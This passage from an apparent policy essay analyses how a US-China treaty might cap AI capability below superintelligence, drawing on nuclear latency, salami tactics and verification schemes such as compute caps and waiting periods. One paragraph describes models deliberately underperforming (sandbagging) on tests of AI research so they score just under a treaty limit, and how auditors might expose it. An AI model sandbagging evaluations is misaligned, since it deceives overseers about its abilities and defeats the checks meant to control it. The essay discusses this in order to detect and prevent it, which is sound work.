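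A ceiling would reduce the fear that an ordinary AI project was a bid for domination, because the rival could compare the project with a rule. But once China had caught up, the ceiling might also leave each country thinking it could win if the agreement failed. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning in "The Manhattan Trap" implies that a rival who expects to win is less likely to attack and more likely to race.

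They are optimistic about inspections because a superintelligence project should look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. That argument is less convincing now than it was in 2024, because automated research can run in the same data centres as permitted work. A lower capability ceiling would preserve more of the difference between banned projects and civilian AI.

### Countries one step from a bomb

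Countries that could build nuclear weapons quickly but have not done so offer the closest historical evidence. Political scientists call this ability nuclear latency, and usually measure it by whether a country has a plant that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two hardest steps. About thirty countries have had at least one such plant. *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists these plants worldwide from 1939 to 2012, and finds that other states were less likely to start military disputes with countries that had them.

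In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), however, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found that latency brought few of the bargaining advantages of actual weapons and could attract outside pressure. In *Influence without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann found evidence that latency can deter enemies and increase a country's influence, but can also trigger conflict and arms races.

These results are hard to interpret because countries do not acquire such plants at random. A country with dangerous neighbours has more reason to build them and would probably be in more disputes anyway. A rich country with strong allies, such as Japan, may have both an enrichment plant and a peaceful neighbourhood without one causing the other.

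Fuhrmann suggests that a latent nuclear state might deter attacks by threatening to build a bomb if provoked, or to build one after an attack and retaliate later. A country at an AI ceiling could make similar threats. A latent state's enemies may also hold back because they suspect it already has a bomb. But similar suspicion would undermine an AI ceiling, since a government that suspects its rival has already crossed it has the strongest reason to cross too.

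Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a country's position is most useful when it is some distance from a nuclear bomb. A country too far away cannot credibly threaten to build one, while a country too close cannot credibly promise not to. If this also holds for AI, a ceiling just below superintelligence would put the United States and China where their promises not to build it were least believable.

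### When rivals attacked

Some governments have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. The raid seems to have made Iraq more determined. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb and that the attack led it to start a secret and much more serious weapons programme. Dan Reiter reported in a 2005 study that the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991, so defenders of the raid can say that it gained ten years.

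Iran was only days from having enough material for a bomb when Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear site at Isfahan. Being one step away did not deter an attack and probably helped provoke one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme.

The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites also left other governments knowing less about its uranium. Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, but inspectors are still shut out of the bombed sites and cannot check what remains there. A strike on data centres could have the same effect, because the attackers could not be sure that nobody had copied the models and moved them.

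Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked nuclear facilities, or seriously considered attacking them, between 1941 and 2000. They found that this was more likely when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged sharply and when the country with the programme was highly autocratic. This helps explain why latency has been dangerous for Iraq and Iran but not for Japan. The United States and China fought in Korea and disagree about a lot, so on this evidence they would find it hard to tolerate each other's latency.

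However, neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both can, which makes an open attack on either far more dangerous than anything Israel risked in 1981. That favours deterrence at the ceiling and makes covert sabotage more likely than bombing. But a government might fear that a superintelligence would give its rival lasting control, whereas a first nuclear bomb would have given Iran some protection but not dominance over its enemies. An attack could also do more harm to the ordinary economy than bombing a reactor would, because large data centres may serve hospitals, banks and factories as well as research.

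### Hotlines and shared warning signs

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. A hotline helps most when both sides want to avoid a clash and one has misunderstood something. It would help nervous governments like those in Schelling's warning-system example, but would do little for Fearon's gunslingers, who understand each other perfectly.

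A crisis channel also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The incident channel that Trump and Xi have since set up for AI has no published rules for when to use it.

Routine notices may do more good than emergency calls. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least a day before launching a long-range ballistic missile. If each side gave similar notice before every large training run, or before switching a data centre from serving customers to research, the other could recognise many false alarms before acting on them. In the example above, only 32% of alarms were real. If notices ruled out nine tenths of the false ones, 83% of the remaining alarms would be real.

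A notice is useful only if it reaches the people watching. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell harmlessly into the sea. Cheaters could also send false notices, so inspectors would still have to check some.

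The two governments could also agree on a list of warning signs and on how each may respond to them. The signs could include an undeclared cluster of chips, a refused inspection or a company's researchers suddenly ceasing to publish. A refused inspection might first lead to a call, then to a demand for access and only later to sanctions. Publishing every sign would help a cheater avoid them, so intelligence agencies would probably keep some secret. They would then have to persuade a suspicious rival that a secret sign was real.

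Schelling thought that a country could gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Schelling (2005) also argues, in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, that military cooperation with a potential enemy can improve a country's own position. Under an AI ceiling, the United States might pay for equipment that lets China confirm what American data centres are doing. An American president would have trouble defending that expense in Congress, but the Chinese government would have less reason to act on a false alarm if it could check for itself.

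## Can the line be moved a little at a time?

Agreed warning signs work best against a sudden breach, such as a hidden cluster of chips. A state could also cross the line in steps so small that none seems worth a crisis, an approach known as salami tactics. The name comes from Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian Communist leader of the late 1940s. According to *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021), he claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

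### Why nobody answers a small step

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling uses a child to illustrate how a line can be moved a little at a time. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

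Governments have the same problem as the parents. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so every commitment has some threshold below which it isn't enforced. A rival can intrude slightly below that threshold, call it an accident if anyone objects, and otherwise treat it as a precedent for going a little further.

Suppose a rival plans ten steps, each of which costs another government 2, while a response costs that government 10. No single step is worth answering, yet the ten together cost 20. If one firm response would stop the current step and all later ones, the total cost depends on when it comes:

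| Government responds at | Already lost | Cost of responding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Step 3 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Step 5 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Step 6 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Step 8 | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Never | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A government that looks ahead should respond at once. If it lets five steps pass, it no longer gains anything by responding, because it would lose only 10 from the remaining five steps.

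In practice, a state deciding whether to respond does not know how many steps will follow. If each step has a chance s of leading to another, the expected number of steps, including the present one, is 1/(1 − s). Responding is worthwhile only if 2/(1 − s) is more than 10, so s must be above 80%. A state using salami tactics therefore gains a lot by persuading others that each step is its last.

The rival may not believe a threat to respond early either. Suppose each response stops only one step, and both sides know there will be ten. Responding would do the government 10 units of harm, while the tenth step would do it only 2, so it would not respond to the tenth. The rival knows this, so responding to the ninth step would not deter the tenth, and the government would not respond to the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

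A government could deter small steps by being somewhat unpredictable about which ones it answers. If the rival gains 2 when a step goes unanswered and loses 10 when the government responds, any chance of a response above one in six is enough to deter it. Schelling compares this to setting an occasional booby trap when a country cannot afford a reliable tripwire. But two nuclear powers that already worry about false alarms would find random retaliation frightening.

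Schelling also thought that an unanswered step changes what later threats mean. He imagines the United States letting the Soviets have California and then attacking in full force when they try to take Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", he writes, because the United States had virtually told them they could have Texas when it gave up California.

### What land grabs show

The political scientist Dan Altman has collected evidence on how states take small gains from one another. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines a fait accompli as taking something limited without the adversary's consent and betting that it will accept the loss instead of escalating. Salami tactics are a series of faits accomplis. Altman illustrates the fait accompli with an armed robber who wants the wallet in a man's hand. The robber could shoot the man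 and take it, or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over. Or he could commit a fait accompli by grabbing the wallet and betting that the man won't fight to get it back.

The bet often succeeds. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, counted 36 times that states had seized islands since 1918, and only the seizure of the Falklands led to war. No outside country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases. Altman also found that states gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by threats. Two-thirds of the land grabs were in grey areas, such as a stretch of unclear border or an island between two countries.

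The evidence for repeated slicing is thinner. Only about seven cases since 1918 look like one state repeatedly taking territory from another, among them Germany's expansion in the 1930s and the long contest over the Spratly Islands. Small seizures can also backfire. In his latest book, which covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, Altman argues that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* (2026).

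A country that loses one island can put troops on the next, which may be why a second seizure is rare. A similar defence would be harder to arrange for a limit on AI capabilities. Maass finds that salami tactics, or taking a little at a time, are more attractive when retaliation would be costly, reversal is unlikely, each step is easy and the victim's fear of further steps can be calmed. All four conditions could apply to AI. Retaliating against a nuclear power is dangerous, researchers cannot unlearn a method, and a company can describe almost any new model as a routine upgrade.

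### A line without an edge

Altman argues that a line invites faits accomplis if it is imprecise, incomplete, hard to verify, or arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish the chosen point from those on either side. A ban on superintelligence could have all four weaknesses.

The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks". Suppose negotiators listed 1,000 such tasks and AI already outperformed every human at 900 of them. "Essentially all" might mean 950 or 999. If each new model added five, no single release would obviously cross the line. Negotiators could also disagree about the list, since one might count writing software as one task and another as fifty.

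Automation of AI research also comes in degrees, although a line drawn there sounds more concrete. At Anthropic, Claude's share of new code was in the low single digits before February 2025 and has since passed 80%. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results.

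Other measures are lower. Anthropic tried Claude's automated code review on past changes and found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's chat website. A government could cite the bugs Claude would have missed as evidence that its companies had not automated research, and its rival could cite the 80% as evidence that they had.

A small increase in the share of research done by AI can also matter more than the percentages suggest. As in the earlier example, even infinitely fast AI could make research only five times as fast if it did 80% of the work, but the limit rises to ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. The one-point rise from 98% to 99% would double the limit, as would the ten-point rise from 80% to 90%. Waiting for experiments may keep real research from getting that far, but the last few percentage points could still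 matter more than all the earlier ones.

Negotiators could instead target the effect of automation, which is how fast AI is improving. Experts disagree about that too. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's own measurements suggest faster improvement since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

### Tests and words

A test score would be easier to write into a treaty, but a test stops being useful once models score near the top. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce published research, they rose from about 20% to nearly 100% in fifteen months. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete, said that Claude Mythos Preview was already near the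 limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A limit based on any of these tests would have needed a new test within a couple of years, and each replacement would have given both sides a chance to move the line.

Companies would also have a new reason to game the tests. The usual worry now is that they train for the questions to get high scores, but under a ceiling they would want scores just below the limit. The AI Futures Project expects that some might make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research, which researchers call sandbagging. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on such tasks to reveal any hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging. It also suggests using an index that combines many tests, including some private ones. An index stays useful longer than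 a single test, but someone has to choose which tests to include.

The two governments already agreed in September 2026 to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to the White House statement that Berkowitz reported. A treaty against superintelligence would therefore need its own definition, and officials who wanted looser limits could argue about which meaning applied. If everyone already calls chatbots superintelligence, an actual superintelligence would also cause less alarm.

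Small steps can also make a sudden breakout easier. In an earlier example, a state a thousandfold short of the line needed six months to cross it, while its rivals needed five months to detect the attempt and respond. Five successive improvements of about 26% each would bring the state to roughly 300-fold short and eliminate its rivals' one-month margin. A government seems very unlikely to end a treaty over any one of these improvements.

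### Drift without cheating

The line could also move unintentionally. Suppose ten companies each improve their models until their own tests read 100, the agreed limit, and that honest errors in the tests have a standard deviation of 5 points. The models' true capability will average 100, but the most capable model will be at about 108 on average, because it belongs to the company whose test underestimated capability the most. If the other companies then take that model as a guide to what the rules allow, and adjust their tests so that it scores 100, the best model in the next round will be at about 115.

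Nobody in this example has lied. Penalties would not help much, because companies that believe they are complying do not expect to pay them. A common test run by outsiders would help, because everyone would be subject to the same error, instead of making ten separate errors and following the most generous one. It would do little about a government that hid its best model from the testers. An agreement needs separate protections against honest error and concealment.

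Inspectors would also have to tell cheating from honest mistakes. Random errors fall on both sides of the line. If each of a company's models was equally likely to be over or under the limit, the chance of five in a row being over would be about 3%. But a company that always gives itself the benefit of the doubt would also be over every time, and might sincerely deny cheating. The 1974 nuclear test limit allowed for one or two slight breaches a year, but this did not prevent years of accusations.

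Some steps may not be the government's idea. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that many small land seizures since 1945 stemmed from military officers' career ambitions. An ambitious research team could similarly take a company past the line before its managers or its government had decided anything. The other government would probably find this explanation hard to believe.

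A rival that notices a small step can also copy it, which the victim of a land grab cannot do. If an American step sets China back by 2 units, a formal response would set it back by 10 and matching the step would set it back by 1, China will match it. The United States then has an excuse for the next step. Neither country has to threaten the other, and after enough rounds both are past the original line. This may be the most likely way for a vague ceiling to fail. It would look calm from outside because there would be no crisis, but it would be a slower version of the race that the ceiling was supposed to stop.

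### Counting compute

The usual remedy is to replace the vague line with something inspectors can count. Zero is the easiest limit to defend, because any use is a violation. A ban on using AI in AI research would have this advantage, but companies in both countries would have to give up tools they already depend on.

A limit on training compute, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, is the next clearest. Its weakness is that better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Suppose they make training three times as efficient each year. To hold capability constant, negotiators would then have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year:

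| Years after signing | Training limit that keeps capability constant (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² |

After a little more than four years, the limit would have to fall to 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft lets anyone train freely. If nobody lowered the limit, the real ceiling would rise. A side that wanted to hold it in place would have to ask the other for a new concession every year, and the other could let the ceiling rise just by delaying.

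Negotiators could reverse this by agreeing at the start that the limit will fall on a fixed schedule unless both sides decide otherwise. Delay would then lower the limit. But the schedule would rest on a guess about future algorithms, and inspectors would have to police ever smaller training runs.

A developer could also get around a compute limit by splitting training into ten runs, each just below the limit and each starting from the model the last one produced. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the computation that went into a model, including the computation used to train the earlier models it was built from and the models that produced its training data. It would still not count what a developer gains by running a finished model for longer or in more copies.

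Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, gives a general warning against preferring tangible indicators. In his view, Cold War arguments about loopholes that favoured the Soviets paid too little attention to Soviet goals, which determined whether the loopholes mattered. He also thinks early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to draw a red line. The warning applies to AI because a government could keep to every numerical limit while preparing to leave the agreement. Still, negotiators can write a number into a treaty much more easily than a judgment about intentions.

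### Waiting periods

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that American legislation include a waiting period before a company may use a new model to build the next one. He describes recursive self-improvement as "a broad spectrum of activities", from AI writing code that filters data to models that build their own successors without human involvement (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He wants a principled way to draw a line between those extremes, and suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

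The AI Futures Project suggested that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic later adopted a shorter delay as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

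These periods differ greatly in what they hold back. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, the newest model could handle longer tasks than the newest one permitted for research by these factors:

| Waiting period | Proposed or adopted by | Newest model's tasks are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | 1.08 |
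| 60 to 90 days | Amodei, for legislation | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Nine months | AI Futures Project | 4.8 |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because every new generation of AI has to wait, but it stays fairly short because research continues with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone fully automated AI research by about two months. The two estimates rest on the same family of forecasting models, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

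Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to a delay of 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Defenders can answer that a company practising alone has to start somewhere. Lifland considers the experiment useful for that reason, though he wants a much longer wait.

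To enforce a waiting period, inspectors need to know when it starts and which models the rule covers. Amodei's proposal applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could replace one large improvement with twenty small ones, none of them significant, and never have to wait. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that the rule covers every incremental improvement. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would prefer to allow exceptions for safety work, but only if companies could not easily abuse them.

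The United States and China would also face the problem that only the developer knows when a model finished training. A Chinese inspector could not check when an American waiting period began without watching the training itself.

### Rationing research

The AI Futures Project also proposes allocation floors, which require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to specified uses. In its example, 70% goes to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. These floors don't require anyone to measure capability.

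Safety research and capability research overlap, so a company could use compute set aside for safety to improve its models. To discourage this, the proposal would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety work. Competitors would then get the benefits of any improvement while the company paid the whole cost. The share of compute set aside for safety would start at around 5% and rise to 25% only if the arrangement produced useful safety research without much progress in capability.

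A company might also get round the rule through its customers, by having an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers do. In an agreement with China, negotiators would also have to decide who counts as an outside customer, because a government ministry or a subsidiary could do forbidden research while listed in the accounts as a customer.

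Growth in compute would also weaken the floors. The world's AI compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year. If a company's compute grew at that rate, the 5% left for capability research would, after three years, equal 88% of all the compute the company has today, and the company would still pass every inspection. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would prevent this, though better algorithms would still weaken the cap. The AI Futures Project adds that a constant percentage delays progress mostly while models are still fairly weak, when delay is least valuable.

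It also considered having outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, with the government setting a maximum, such as 1% a month. This would target what people fear much better than a limit on the share of compute, but two assessors could look at the same company and estimate its risk at 0.5% and 5%. Between rivals, this would bring back the vagueness that the countable limits were meant to remove. Lifland now prefers caps on research compute to rules that block models based on their capability and safety.

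### Deciding on the response beforehand

The Institute for Progress proposes that the government specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work into wider use of existing AI or into research on making automation safer. People who doubt that AI research will ever be fully automated could accept such a rule, because they expect it never to apply.

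If-then thresholds make it harder to argue after each step that it was harmless. But a threshold is only as measurable as its triggering condition. The Institute for Progress gives no numbers and lists which activities to cover as an open question. It wrote the proposal for American policy, but also recommends using the dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress.

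Two rivals could go further and agree on graduated responses. In the first example, small steps worked because the government lost 2 from each one but would have lost 10 by responding. Suppose the agreement allowed a smaller response that took 1 from the government and 3 from its rival. Answering every step would then be worthwhile, and the rival would end up 1 worse off after each step, having gained 2 and lost 3. The two sides might agree to retest a model jointly if it is slightly over the limit, switch it off if the excess is larger, and release the other country from the same rule if the excess is larger still.

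These responses have to depend on a model's total distance from the original line. If inspectors compared each model only with the one before, the tenth small step would bring the same mild response as the first. The penalty also has to exceed the gain from crossing the line, or a rich company will gladly pay it.

Schelling describes a mild response that worked. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy that France intended to annex. Expelling them by force would have split the Allies, so President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army, which depended on American supplies, would get no more until it left. The United States could similarly threaten to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, but it already withholds the best ones, so it has less left to take away.

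Responses might be more credible if they were automatic. Altman thinks that a clear declaration does not solve the problem of faits accomplis and that tripwires are often the best deterrent. In West Berlin, for example, a small American garrison could not have held the city but would have brought the United States into a war. He adds that setting up a tripwire can itself be provocative. For an AI ceiling, the equivalent might be tamper-resistant hardware that halts a training run at an agreed amount of computation, so that neither president would have to choose between a crisis and a concession each time. But such hardware could act only on what it could count, so it might stop an oversized training run but not a laboratory that was gradually automating its research.
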